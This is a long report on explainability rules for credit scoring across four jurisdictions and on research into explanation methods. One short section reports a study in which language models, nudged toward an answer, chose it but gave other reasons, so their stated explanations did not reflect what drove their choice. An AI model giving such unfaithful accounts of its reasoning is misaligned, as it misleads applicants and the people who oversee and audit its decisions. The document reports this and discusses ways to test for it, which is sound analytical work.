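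Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Institutionalizing explainability in credit scoring*, find that current rules create rights and duties but don't specify how to verify that an explanation matches the model. They worry that a firm can choose the most convenient of several plausible accounts. Firms can also manipulate explanations, so a supervisor can't rely on an explanation just because it came from a recognised tool.

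### Tests of lenders' tools

FinRegLab and two Stanford professors, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, ran an early test of the tools that companies sell to lenders, to see whether the tools' output could help lenders meet their legal duties. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) lists the seven participating companies as Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also tested open-source tools.

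*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers built a logistic regression, which is a traditional statistical model, and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. Some of the companies supplied their own models. The main study assessed the tools' fidelity, consistency and usability for both adverse action notices and fair lending.

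FinRegLab concluded that some tools can provide important information about how machine-learning models work. But Blattner and colleagues found that reasonable descriptions of the same model may disagree, so they argue that a description should relate to a specific policy goal.

Their fairness test shows why the goal matters. US lenders may have to look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that predicts about as well but harms protected groups less. The companies listed the ten features that contributed most to the disparities in each model. Two responses then recommended dropping the features most closely related to the disparities. Dropping them made the models' predictions much worse without making the models significantly fairer. Tools that automatically searched many alternative models did significantly better.

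So a description of what drives a result can be informative but a poor guide to changing it. The refused applicant in the worked example has the same problem when the notice directs her to her income. Vendors have had time to improve their software since the 2022 test, but better software won't solve this problem.

Explanation methods are more useful to developers than to a bank's customers, who usually can't follow up a clue with further tests on the model. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from dogs. An explanation method revealed that it was relying on the snow in the background. The method didn't have to be exact, because the developers could check for themselves.

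### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

A refused applicant may want advice on how to qualify next time, or she may think the lender has made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues concentrate on the second case and distinguish two kinds of error. One is refusing someone who would have repaid. The other is misjudging what the applicant's data implies, so that the lender refuses her even though her true chance of repaying, given her real data, was above its threshold for acceptance.

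Lenders can't altogether avoid rejecting applicants who would have repaid, because some people with poor prospects do repay. But if an applicant can prove that a rejection broke the lender's own policy, a lender that takes its policy seriously should reverse the decision.

Many scholars expect explanations that clash with common sense to help a loan applicant recognise when a model is wrong. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. She finds this absurd and concludes that the model is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a clash does reveal an error somewhere among applicants similar to her, but the model may still be right about her.

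They reach the same kind of result for two other methods, counterfactuals and anchors. A counterfactual may show that the lender would have approved an almost identical applicant. If the two applicants deserve the same treatment, one of the decisions is wrong, but the mistake could be approving the other applicant. The anchors method, which looks for a set of facts that is nearly always enough to produce the model's decision in similar cases, has the same limitation.

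These results depend on common sense being correct, and it often isn't. A lender may have to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently because only one of them can legally sign the contract. A very high income can be a bad sign if it comes from volatile self-employment. Most models also make some mistakes, so proof of a mistake near the applicant's case is a reason to look further but not to overturn the refusal.

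Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would help applicants more. The first is evidence that the lender's data is incorrect. If the lender recorded a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, and the model would approve the applicant without it, the lender can hardly defend the refusal without doubting its own model. To show this, the applicant needs to know what data the lender used and be able to run the model on corrected values. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting her test a limited set of inputs.

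The second is evidence the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. An employee reviewing the case can consider this evidence even if the model has no field for it.

The third is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices during training, and different choices can produce models that predict equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 35 would approve the applicant while 65 would reject her. Whichever decision is right, at least 35 models are wrong about her. This is a serious weakness in a decision the bank presents as objective.

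The refusal may still have been right, since 65 of the 100 models would also have refused her. The figure seems a better reason for a careful human review than for automatic approval. It is also reliable only if the 100 models are a fair sample, which the applicant can't check. But she can learn from it how close the decision was to going the other way, which she can never learn from a list of principal reasons.

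An applicant can still use a list of reasons to decide which part of her file to check first. A wrong entry in the file is among the strongest evidence she could find for challenging the decision.

### Whether customers notice mistakes

In February 2025 the FCA published *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of explanations for customers. In the trial, 8,860 UK adults judged five invented credit decisions. They imagined themselves as the applicant, decided whether to accept or challenge each decision, and earned money for correct answers.

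A small decision tree made the decisions. It was right about one approval and one refusal, and wrong about three refusals. In one of these, it used a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, it relied entirely on a real debt collection record and ignored the applicant's £180,000 income. In the third, it did not consider other relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

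The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it hadn't used, along with the sources and the averages for past applicants. The second listed only the features the algorithm had used, with their importance and whether each helped or hurt. The third added sources and averages to the second. The fourth also gave the exact rule behind the decision. The table shows the results for the first explanation and how much each of the others differed from it, in percentage points.

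| Measure | All available data | Features used | Features, sources and averages | The same plus the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted overreliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted that relevant features were ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

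People who learned more about the algorithm's logic were more confident and less accurate. Belton and colleagues suggest that a stated rule encourages people to check whether the algorithm followed it rather than whether the rule is sensible. They also suggest that wrong data is easier to spot in a shorter list. The trial wasn't designed to test either idea.

Between 93% and 95% of participants accepted the correct refusal whichever explanation they saw, so those who saw all the data weren't challenging every refusal. This is evidence against another possible reading, that people with less information challenged more decisions, which would have helped them because three of the five were wrong.

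The trial has other limits. Every group got some explanation, so the trial can't show whether a poor explanation is better than none. A real applicant knows her own finances and badly wants the loan, which might make her more alert than someone paid a small amount to judge a stranger's case. Real lenders also get far fewer than three in five decisions wrong, and people may look less carefully when they don't expect mistakes.

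The pattern still matters for the design of explanation duties, because an American statement of principal reasons resembles the list of features used. It should help an applicant notice a debt that isn't hers, but it may not prompt her to ask why the lender ignored her income. For that, she would need to see what information the lender had but didn't use, which explanation duties rarely require lenders to disclose.

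Comprehension also depended on what the researchers asked. Participants who saw each feature's importance were 16 to 18 points better at identifying the most important one, as expected, because the explanation gave them the answer. But only 46% of those who saw all the data understood the algorithm's role in the process, and adding the features, sources, averages and rule reduced this by 12 points. More than 90% of every group said they found the explanation helpful, so a firm that tested its letters by asking customers whether they were helpful would miss these differences in comprehension.

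An explanation can also make people less likely to contest a decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about research on courts, reports that explaining how the AI worked increased people's trust in rulings and reduced their intention to appeal unfavourable ones. That is a good outcome if the ruling was right. But if similar effects occur in lending, a bank could reduce complaints by improving its explanations without improving its decisions.

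### Compliance without understanding

Górski argues that technical explanations can create a "regulatory fiction", in which a firm formally complies with the law but the customer learns nothing she can use. He cites studies, some of them his own, in which lawyers and other users didn't know how to interpret the output of LIME, SHAP and similar tools. Lawyers are used to facts and arguments, but the tools gave them passages of text with the influential words highlighted.

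Górski wants firms to *justify* decisions instead. A judge's written reasons set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, which the parties can dispute. They don't describe the brain activity that produced her decision. If she relies on an expert, she can't just report that the expert decided. Górski argues that a bank relying on a credit score should likewise explain why the applicant's circumstances and the relevant rules led to a refusal.

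This would probably give customers something more readable and easier to contest. But a bank can write a plausible justification for a decision that its model made on other grounds. If the model penalised an applicant for where she shops, a well-argued letter about her modest income could still hide the real reason. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", so the bank would have to provide evidence that its justification matches the model. The comparison with judges is also limited, because a higher court can decide a case afresh from the evidence, while a customer may only get a review by the bank that refused her.

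*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examines European legal requirements for explanations in data protection, fiduciary duties, and product safety and liability. It concludes that each field of law needs explanations with different properties, and that existing methods don't fully provide them. The main weaknesses are correctness and the lack of good estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation.

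*The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed technical explanations to legal scholars and asked for their reasoning. The scholars' views ranged from sceptical to optimistic, and the researchers couldn't say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The later Dun & Bradstreet judgment didn't approve any particular software either.

According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a more recent systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so. Lenders thus have to choose an explanation method before lawyers or computer scientists can tell them which one is adequate.

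### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model that recommends refusing an applicant can also write a fluent explanation, but the reasoning it gives may not be what produced the recommendation. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged test questions to nudge language models towards a particular answer. The models often chose that answer as a result, but gave other reasons for their choice.

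Those models are now old, but newer ones still need checking. A lender could test a stated reason by changing the relevant fact and running the model again. If the model gives irregular income as the reason but still rejects the same applicant with a steady salary, the stated reason is at best incomplete. The lender could also use a separate scoring model for the decision, and use the language model only to put the calculated reasons into plain words. Someone would then have to check those words against the figures, which is much easier.

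### Would simpler models avoid the problem?

Cynthia Rudin and others respond to these difficulties by arguing that lenders should use models that people can follow. Suppose the lender in the worked example used a scorecard that always deducted 40 points for the applicant's income, 50 for her card use and 30 for her short history. She would still score 580, but the deduction for each feature would no longer depend on the others. All three questions would therefore have the same answer: 50 points for card use, 40 for income and 30 for history.

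Finding these numbers would not require a post hoc method, and nobody could dispute that they described the model. They would be worse news for the applicant, though, because no single change would gain her the 60 points she needs.

The scorecard is also less accurate if heavy card use is riskier for people with short histories. The lender could account for this by deducting 40 points for income, 30 for card use and 10 for short history, plus another 40 when heavy card use and a short history occur together. That reproduces every score in the original table. The three rankings then diverge again, because the divergence comes from the interaction and not from the opacity of the model. But the lender and the applicant can now both see the interaction, and the lender can name the combination as a reason in the notice.

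With three features, the lender loses no accuracy by doing this. A model with hundreds of features may contain more interactions than anyone could list, and a readable model would have to leave most of them out. How much accuracy the lender would lose depends on the data.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* summarises a decade of comparisons on credit data. Models that combine many decision trees usually predict best, but their margin over a well-tuned logistic regression is "material but not overwhelming". In the paper's own tests, two tree-based models also beat every neural network. A lender that chooses a neural network for ordinary application data may therefore lose some accuracy as well as interpretability.

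Blattner and colleagues found that the more complex models in their study generally predicted better than the simpler ones and also did better on measures of disparity between groups. A lender that insisted on the simplest model to explain its decisions better might therefore treat some groups worse.

These results can be reconciled with the Duke team's success in the FICO competition, because a plain logistic regression is only one kind of interpretable model and often not the best. If a carefully designed interpretable model could close part of the gap between logistic regression and the leading black box, then that gap overstates how much performance is lost by choosing an interpretable model. Lenders seldom know whether such a model could do this, because building one takes time and skill.

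Black-box models can help developers build more transparent ones. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) argues that post hoc explanation alone doesn't make a model light or transparent enough for regulated uses such as calculating capital. It proposes a hybrid approach that also draws on post hoc interpretations of a black-box model. This suits explanation methods because developers can test any suggested pattern before adding it to the final model.

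A readable model leaves much of the customer's problem unsolved. The FCA trial used a small decision tree, which is about as interpretable as a model can be, and the people who saw its exact rule were the worst at spotting its errors. Arbitrary choices can also make equally good simple models disagree about the same person. But Freiesleben and colleagues note that when several models have an equal claim to be right, a lender can choose between them on other grounds, including whether its staff can read the model.

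## Where do the national duties overlap, and where do they conflict?

A lender that refuses the same applicant in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Quebec owes her a different explanation in each place. It can nearly always comply with one duty without breaching another, because the laws mostly differ in how much they require. The few contradictions concern standard wording and the use of sensitive data.

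### One applicant in four places

The applicant in the earlier worked example scored 580 against a pass mark of 640 because of her income, heavy card use and short credit history. Suppose an online bank uses the same model in all four places and lets the software refuse her without human involvement. The bank got her card use and credit history from a credit bureau.

| | United States | Germany | United Kingdom | Quebec |
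| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Any refusal | Any automated processing in the credit check; further rights if software decides alone | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Decision based exclusively on automated processing |
| Timing | Within 30 days of a complete application | Refusal without delay; explanation after she asks | With the decision, in the draft guidance | Notice of automation by the time of the decision; reasons after she asks |
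| Automatic or on request | The lender either gives reasons at once or tells her she can ask | Use of automation and route to a review automatic; explanation on request | Automatic | Notice of automation automatic; reasons on request |
| Content | Principal reasons; bureau's details, score and key factors | Logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | Information about the decision; in the draft guidance, its rationale; bureau's details | Data used, reasons, principal factors and parameters |
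| Human review | No general right | Yes, on request | Yes, on request | She can submit observations to an employee able to review the decision |
| Trade secrets | No exception for principal reasons, but no duty to disclose weights | An authority or court weighs each case | No specific rule in the new articles | No exception in section 12.1 |

In the United States, the bank could write only "income, card use, length of credit history". In Germany, for the same refusal by the same model, she could ask how those facts affected her application. An expert report for the German consumer federation vzbv (2024) attributes this right to the opacity of automated credit checks. Unlike the US list, a good answer would tell her what to do next, by explaining that lower card use alone would have got her the loan and that a higher income alone would not.

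Germany implemented the directive through the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), which took effect on 20 November. According to the act's standard form, a lender that refuses someone because of a database query must also tell them the result, immediately and free of charge. This duty resembles the American and British duties to identify the credit bureau.

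If an employee had weighed the score and made the decision, only the American and German duties to explain it would remain.

### Could one letter satisfy all four?

The bank could write a letter whose main part worked everywhere. It would have to include:

- the bank's name and address, the refusal, and the fact that software alone made the decision
- the principal reasons, in a short list near the top
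- the personal data the model used, where it came from, and her right to have it corrected
- a plain account of how the model treated her data, including what change would have led to approval
- the bureau's name, address and telephone number, and her rights to a free copy of her file and to dispute errors in it
- any credit score the bank used, with its date, the range of possible scores and the key factors behind it
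- how to give her view and ask a person to review the decision
- a referral to debt advice, where relevant.

In Quebec the letter would also have to be available in French. The bank would give every applicant information that German and Quebec law require only on request, and it would offer Americans a review that federal law doesn't require.

Two passages would still have to change from country to country. One is the American paragraph on discrimination law and the agency that enforces it. The CFPB lets lenders vary the wording slightly, for example by mentioning a similar state law, but the paragraph would mislead a German applicant about which law protects her and where to complain.

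The passage about the bureau is harder to reconcile. A US lender must state that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't explain it. The statutory notice for home loan applicants, reproduced on GovInfo, also says that the bureau "plays no part in the decision". Under the SCHUFA ruling, as cep's *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring* summarises it, the automated calculation of a score can itself be the decision. If a German applicant were refused because of the bureau's score, the US wording would steer her away from the bureau, which owes her an explanation. The bank can avoid the contradiction by putting each country's passage on a separate page.

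### Information that several laws require

The remaining frictions between national laws are of three types, and a firm's options depend on the type. Duplication occurs when several laws require the same information. Divergence occurs when one law is stricter than another, so a firm that follows the stricter law satisfies both. A true conflict occurs when complying with one law means breaking another.

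Duties often overlap even within one country. In the US, both ECOA and the FCRA require a lender to write to an applicant it refuses because of her credit report. The CFPB's sample forms combine the two sets of disclosures in one notice, so a lender that uses them has little extra work.

German borrowers could be told three times that software personalised their price. The act published in the Bundesgesetzblatt requires a lender that personalises an offer by automated processing to tell the customer so clearly, and this duty applies in addition to the GDPR's. The act's standard information form also has a line stating that automated decision-making personalised the price. Only the GDPR might entitle borrowers to find out how the price was set.

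The authorities' roles overlap too. According to banking.vision's *High-risk AI in banking*, a consultancy's guide, the German financial supervisor BaFin now monitors whether financial firms comply with the AI Act. Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, so they and BaFin could both examine explanations from the same model.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's national bank supervisors, has looked for overlaps and contradictions between the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and obligations in EU banking and payments law, concentrating on credit scoring. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA letter outcome of EBA's AI Act mapping exercise* (2025) reports that the EBA sent the results to the European Commission in a letter dated 21 November 2025 and published the letter on 17 December, with the detailed comparison in an annex.

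A bank can meet some of its duties under the AI Act by following existing governance rules, but the EBA also listed related obligations for which the Act makes no such allowance. For these, the bank must satisfy both sets of rules and may have to document the same control twice.

The EBA found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and banking rules, and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. *AI regulation in financial services*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, warns that the two may still not fit together perfectly. A bank can't assume that it complies with the AI Act just because its banking supervisor is satisfied.

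That caution is fair, since laws can be free of contradictions and still require a lot of repeated work. The EBA also compared the AI Act only with banking and payments law, so its finding doesn't show how either fits with the GDPR, and it has no bearing on whether a German bank's explanation would be adequate in Quebec.

### A short list or a full account

American law favours giving a few reasons for a decision, while the CJEU requires an account of the procedure actually applied. These duties need not conflict, because the limit of four reasons in the CFPB's commentary is only advice.

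The FCRA's cap on key factors is binding, but it limits only the list of factors behind a credit score, so it doesn't stop the bank from explaining its own decision at greater length elsewhere in the letter.

A full explanation therefore satisfies both Regulation B and European law if the principal reasons stand out. A bank that left them until the third page would risk breaking Regulation B, and probably also the European requirement to be concise. More detail may not help the applicant, since participants in the FCA's trial became worse at spotting some errors when they saw more of the algorithm's logic.

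The duties also differ on timing and human review, but do not conflict on either. A lender that replies without delay meets the American 30-day limit, and no American rule stops it from offering human review.

Legislators have less freedom than lenders to adopt the stricter rule. According to a Bundestag document, the Consumer Credit Directive aims at full harmonisation, so in principle member states may not make their rules stricter or looser. Germany probably could not, on its own, require every refusal letter to give the principal reasons, as India does, although German lenders could already choose to include them.

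### Secrecy of the model

None of the four jurisdictions requires a lender to keep its own model secret from customers. Trade secret law gives the owner protection that it can waive, so a bank that explains too much may lose a commercial advantage but doesn't break the law.

A model bought from a vendor is more difficult, because the contract may forbid the bank to disclose how the model works. The bank could then have to choose between breaking the contract and failing to explain a refusal. US law partly solves this problem. According to the text on GovInfo, it voids contract terms that prohibit a lender or credit bureau from disclosing a credit score, but this doesn't cover the formula behind the score. In Germany, the bank can send the disputed details to an authority or court instead.

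National rules on secrecy therefore mostly differ without conflicting, since a bank can usually comply with all of them by following the one that requires the most disclosure. But doing so exposes its secrets in every country, because competitors in the United States can also read a detailed account given to German customers. This gives the bank a reason to tell each customer no more than her own country requires.

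Rules against tipping off, by contrast, can create a true conflict with a duty to explain, which legislators usually resolve by writing an exception.

### Sensitive data and tests for discrimination

To test whether its model rejects more people from one ethnic group, a bank must know or estimate applicants' ethnicity. In the United States, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask personal loan applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex, except in voluntary self-tests. Many lenders estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses instead.

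The German act in the Bundesgesetzblatt carries over the directive's ban on using special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, in a consumer's credit check. The act doesn't mention using such data to test the model later, but the GDPR separately forbids any processing of it without a specific ground. The AI Act provides one for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, under strict conditions.

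The UK has an exception to its restrictions on using sensitive data for monitoring equality of treatment. Quebec generally requires express consent before a firm uses sensitive information for a new purpose. The categories of sensitive data also differ. Sex isn't a special category under the GDPR, so a German bank may find it easier than an American one to check whether its model treats women worse than men.

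A lender could comply with all these rules on personal loans by never collecting the data it needs to check for discrimination, so the rules diverge but do not conflict. Complying this way is unattractive, because the lender would not find out whether it discriminates, and explanations to individual applicants can't reveal that either.

A true conflict exists only where one law requires data that another prohibits lenders from processing. American mortgage rules come closest, though the conflict will rarely arise. These rules have long required lenders to ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex, and to record their own impression if someone who applies in person declines to answer. If a lender marketed such mortgages to people living in Germany, it could also be subject to the GDPR, which does not allow lenders to process data on ethnicity just because a foreign statute requires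 it. The applicant's explicit consent would solve most cases, but American law would still require the lender to record the ethnicity of someone who applied in person and declined to give it.

### Banks and supervisors under the same law

Uncertainty about a single country's rules may trouble banks as much as differences between countries. In *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) held 13 interviews with 21 employees of three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. The interviews covered the use of AI in consumer credit, credit risk management and money laundering detection.

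The researchers listed ten types of information, including the reasons for a particular outcome, the training data and the names of the people accountable for the system, and asked the authorities and the banks which were relevant to supervisors. The authorities marked all ten for every use. The banks generally marked fewer, but their five sets of answers varied widely. One bank marked all ten for consumer credit, and another set, on money laundering, differed from the authorities' only by marking one type as partly relevant. The other three sets marked six, six and four.

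Those three sets all left out the reasons for a particular outcome, which is what a refused applicant most wants to know. Kuiper and colleagues suggest that bank staff tended to think of explainability as a property of the model, while supervisors also wanted to know how the wider system was designed and who was responsible for it. They recommend separate requirements for the model and the system.

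The study used a small Dutch sample, and the bank employees may have known the law less well than the supervisors. One of the four researchers worked at the Dutch central bank, which is a supervisor. The interviews also predate the AI Act, and most of the lending models they covered were logistic regressions with 10 to 15 variables.

A bank had deliberately given the employees who used its mortgage model little information about how it worked, so that they couldn't manipulate the results. This matters more now because, under the UK's draft guidance, an employee's involvement is meaningful only if she understands the system. If a British lender copied this safeguard, the decisions its employees reviewed could count as automated.

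For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 people, most of them European, between April and November 2025. Twelve worked at banks, including two at development banks, and the others at AI vendors, consultancies and an electronic money firm. The study counts regulators among its participants, but the ones it lists were internal, and none worked for a supervisory authority. Each participant ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and explained the order. The researchers analysed the explanations but ran no statistics on the rankings.

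One study calls the result a trilemma of accuracy, compliance and explainability. Its participants described something closer to three requirements that a model must meet than the usual trilemma, in which only two of three things are possible. They wouldn't use a model that was inaccurate or broke the rules, and their colleagues wouldn't use one they couldn't understand. When a data scientist showed SHAP charts to a business team, nobody could follow them, so the data scientist had to translate them into descriptions the team recognised.

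Two project managers at one bank said that the European Central Bank and the EBA don't allow black-box models, such as neural networks, for making decisions. That is stricter than the central bank's 2025 guide, which accepts machine learning in capital models under certain conditions. It is unclear from the interviews whether this bank has given up models that the rules allow or supervisors are stricter in practice than on paper.

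The Dutch study found a similar impasse. The authorities said they didn't in principle restrict types of AI, but banks held back because they didn't know what the authorities would accept. The authorities, in turn, were waiting for real examples before deciding what to allow.

### What divergence costs firms

The best-known estimate of the cost of divergent regulation comes from a 2018 survey of more than 250 compliance leaders at financial institutions. Business at OECD, which represents employers' organisations, and the International Federation of Accountants ran the survey and estimated that divergence costs institutions 5% to 10% of their annual turnover, or more than $780 billion a year worldwide. The respondents had an interest in simpler rules. The survey also covered financial regulation in general, so explanation duties can account for only a small part of the total.

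The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that institutions have to make conservative assumptions because they are unsure which statistical techniques count as AI. This is plausible and matches what the Dutch banks said, but the firm gives no figure, and it sells advice on the problem.

The interview studies contain some numbers, but none isolates the burden of differences between countries. A supervisor told Kuiper and colleagues that the first bank to use a new AI method in a credit risk model should expect to wait at least a year and a half for approval. Before that, the bank must run the model alongside its existing one for at least three years. This substantial delay results from strict rules, and it would remain if every country adopted the same ones.

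A participant interviewed by Evite and colleagues described a black-box scoring model in Asia that used unconventional data, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. He said it had increased the bank's credit card base by 40%. The researchers link such projects to lighter regulation. A stricter country might forgo similar growth, but the figure comes from one employee, whose account doesn't include how many of the new customers later defaulted.

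In the same study, a manager whose bank used AI on a small scale reported no major costs from generating explanations, but a developer at the same bank warned that searching for counterfactuals is very expensive with a large model.

The cost of the letter that satisfies all four jurisdictions would depend mainly on human review, because the bank designs the text only once. Suppose the bank refuses 100,000 people a year, 2% of them ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 1,000 hours a year, less than one full-time job. If 20% asked, the bank would need about six more employees. Telling every applicant how to get a review would probably lead more of them to ask, which gives a lender a reason to keep sending Americans the shorter letter.

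## What would a common standard based on intent require?

An intent-based standard would state what an explanation must help someone do and judge the explanation by whether it does so, without prescribing a method. The idea comes from *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements* (Chen and Storchan, 2021), a workshop paper by two JPMorgan researchers. "Intent" here means the intended use of an explanation, not a lender's intent to discriminate.

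### A bank's case against a single method

Chen and Storchan wrote soon after five US agencies had asked firms about their use of AI. They noted that the main American rules on lending and models predate modern machine learning, reviewed the research on explanation methods, and identified seven challenges:

1. People need explanations for different purposes, and each method suits only some of them.
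2. The right method also depends on the data and the type of model.
3. People interpret explanations in their own ways and tend to trust them too much.
4. Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether an explanation is correct.
5. Methods can give unstable or distorted results. For example, two nearly identical features can share the credit, so that both look unimportant.
6. Firms can manipulate methods that rank features.
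7. A detailed explanation can expose a model that the firm wants to keep secret.

Later tests on credit data support several of these points, including that methods disagree. Together, the points make a case against prescribing one technique. Needs, data, models and readers differ, so a regulator that made SHAP compulsory would get poor answers to many questions. A firm proves little by using an approved method, because nobody can certify an explanation as correct and firms can manipulate the methods. More detail isn't always better, because of secrecy. Chen and Storchan conclude that firms should work out what a particular person needs in a particular case and then choose the technique.

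The evidence offered on secrecy is weaker than the rest. JPMorgan's retail bank, Chase, had an unpublished "5/24" rule against giving certain credit cards to people who had opened five or more cards in the past 24 months. Applicants worked out the rule by comparing the bank's decisions, so vaguer explanations would not have kept it secret. The secret the bank lost was also useful to anyone planning to apply.

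Despite its title, the paper discusses only American law and does not draft an international rule. It is mainly about matching methods to needs across a financial firm's many uses of AI. Chen and Storchan don't say who should decide what a recipient needs, or how a supervisor could tell whether a firm had met the need. A well-matched method can still produce a wrong answer, so a legal standard would also need a way to test the result. Banks also have an interest in a flexible standard that lets them choose the method.

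### Five purposes and a test for each

No legislator or supervisor has adopted a complete standard of this kind. The scheme below combines the purposes behind existing duties with research on how people use explanations.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) identifies two broad aims for explanations in EU policy documents and the philosophical literature. They are to build trust and to let people act, for example by contesting a decision or doing better next time. The scheme leaves out trust because a firm can also win it with a persuasive but false explanation. In the FCA's trial, most people who had missed serious mistakes still found their explanation helpful.

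| Purpose | Recipient | Question to answer | Acceptable evidence | Test of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting an error | The applicant and whoever reviews her case | Did the lender use wrong data or ignore a relevant fact? | The data used, its sources, and relevant data the lender held but didn't use | Test readers find planted errors, and the lender reverses refusals that depended on real ones |
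| Improving the next application | The applicant | What could she change to get approved? | A change within her power that the lender has run through the model | Applicants who make the change get approved |
| Detecting discrimination | A supervisor or court | Does the model treat a protected group worse, and would another model do less harm? | Results for all applicants by group, and a search for alternatives | The checks reveal a bias that testers have planted |
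| Checking that the model is sound | Validators and the supervisor | Does the model predict well for reasons that will last? | Its main drivers, its behaviour under changed inputs, and a comparison with a well-built simple model | Validators find planted faults before the model goes live |
| Holding the firm to account | A supervisor, court or ombudsman | Who approved the model, on what evidence, and who must put things right? | Records of versions, approvals, tests and human reviews | An outsider can reconstruct a past decision and identify who was responsible |

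A regulator could test whether people can find errors by repeating the FCA's trial with a lender's own letters and invented applicants. The test would also have to check that the lender reruns the application with the right data after an error is found.

Before sending the letter, a lender can check its advice on reapplying by running the changed values through the model. But if the lender later replaces the model, an applicant who followed the advice may be rejected again. In an experiment by Bordt and colleagues on the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for another. The standard could therefore require the lender to say how long its advice holds and to honour it for that time.

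Testing a model directly may give better evidence of whether it discriminates than any explanation. Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to run such tests and ignore the firm's own explanations, because a firm has no incentive to choose explanations that reveal discrimination. An intent-based standard would allow this, since it would accept any evidence that shows whether the model discriminates.

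A supervisor could test how well a bank checks its models for soundness by having someone train a copy of a model on records that contain a known false pattern, such as repayments that borrowers made only because of temporary government support. If the bank's validators can't find the pattern with their usual methods, those methods are unlikely to catch a false pattern in a model the bank actually uses.

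### Which duties already serve which purpose

Some authorities already judge explanations by their use, as the CJEU did in Dun & Bradstreet Austria and Colorado does in its insurance rules. Other duties fit the five purposes less closely.

| Purpose | Duties that serve it | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting an error | The FCRA's right to dispute a credit report, the GDPR's right of access, recalculation in South Korea | Lenders rarely have to disclose relevant data they ignored |
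| Improving the next application | Regulation B's principal reasons, in part; the explanation that the CJEU suggested for CK | Lenders don't have to check that a stated reason points to a change that works |
| Detecting discrimination | Colorado's insurance law; notices under Regulation B, as a first clue | One person's reasons reveal little about a group |
| Checking that the model is sound | SR 26-2, SS1/23, Guideline E-23, EU capital rules | The American guidance excludes generative AI |
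| Holding the firm to account | The named senior manager under SS1/23; documentation and oversight under the AI Act | Lender, credit bureau and vendor may each hold only part of the answer |

Regulation B uses one document for several purposes. Its list of up to four factors does a little to inform applicants and deter discrimination, but applicants can't learn from it which change would be enough for approval, and investigators can't see how other applicants fared.

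Countries could share the questions and tests without adopting the same procedures. India could still require reasons with every refusal while Germany required an explanation only on request. A lender active in both countries would then build and test one explanation but send it at different times in each.

### What the refused applicant would receive

The applicant in the worked example scored 580 against a pass mark of 640. Under this scheme, she would get a letter in two parts.

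One part would help her look for errors. It would list her income, card use and length of credit history as the lender recorded them, with the source of each, and any relevant data the lender held but didn't use, such as her savings. Suppose she sees that the bureau has added someone else's card debt to her file, and that her true card use matches the reference applicant's. With the right figure she scores 650, and the lender should approve her. If the mistake had been in her income, correcting it to the reference level would have raised her score only to 620. The lender would still have to correct the record, but the refusal would stand.

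The other part would explain how to succeed next time, which she could do just by reducing her card use to the reference level. She wouldn't need Shapley values or any other ranking.

She couldn't learn from the letter whether the model discriminates. Suppose most recent immigrants have short credit histories. The model deducts an extra 40 points from people who combine a short history with heavy card use, so it may refuse immigrants more often. A supervisor would compare approval rates and check whether a version without the extra deduction predicts about as well. National law would determine the legal consequences of the result. Under the amended Regulation B, for example, such a disparity is not unlawful by itself. Two countries can therefore use the same test even if they disagree about which results are illegal.

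To decide whether the extra deduction is justified, the bank's validators would check whether earlier borrowers with both features defaulted more often than the separate effects of each would predict, and whether this was true in bad years as well as good ones. For accountability, the bank would keep the version of the model that scored her, the name of whoever approved the pass mark of 640, and a record of any human review.

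The two parts of the letter need different amounts of detail. An applicant looking for errors benefits from a long list of data, while one who wants advice needs only a sentence or two. In its second report, the Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence (FIFAI), a Canadian group of financial firms, officials and academics, recommends "tiered" disclosure, which starts with a summary and lets customers ask for more. This would keep letters short, but people who don't suspect a mistake may never ask for the longer version. The summary should therefore include the facts most worth checking.

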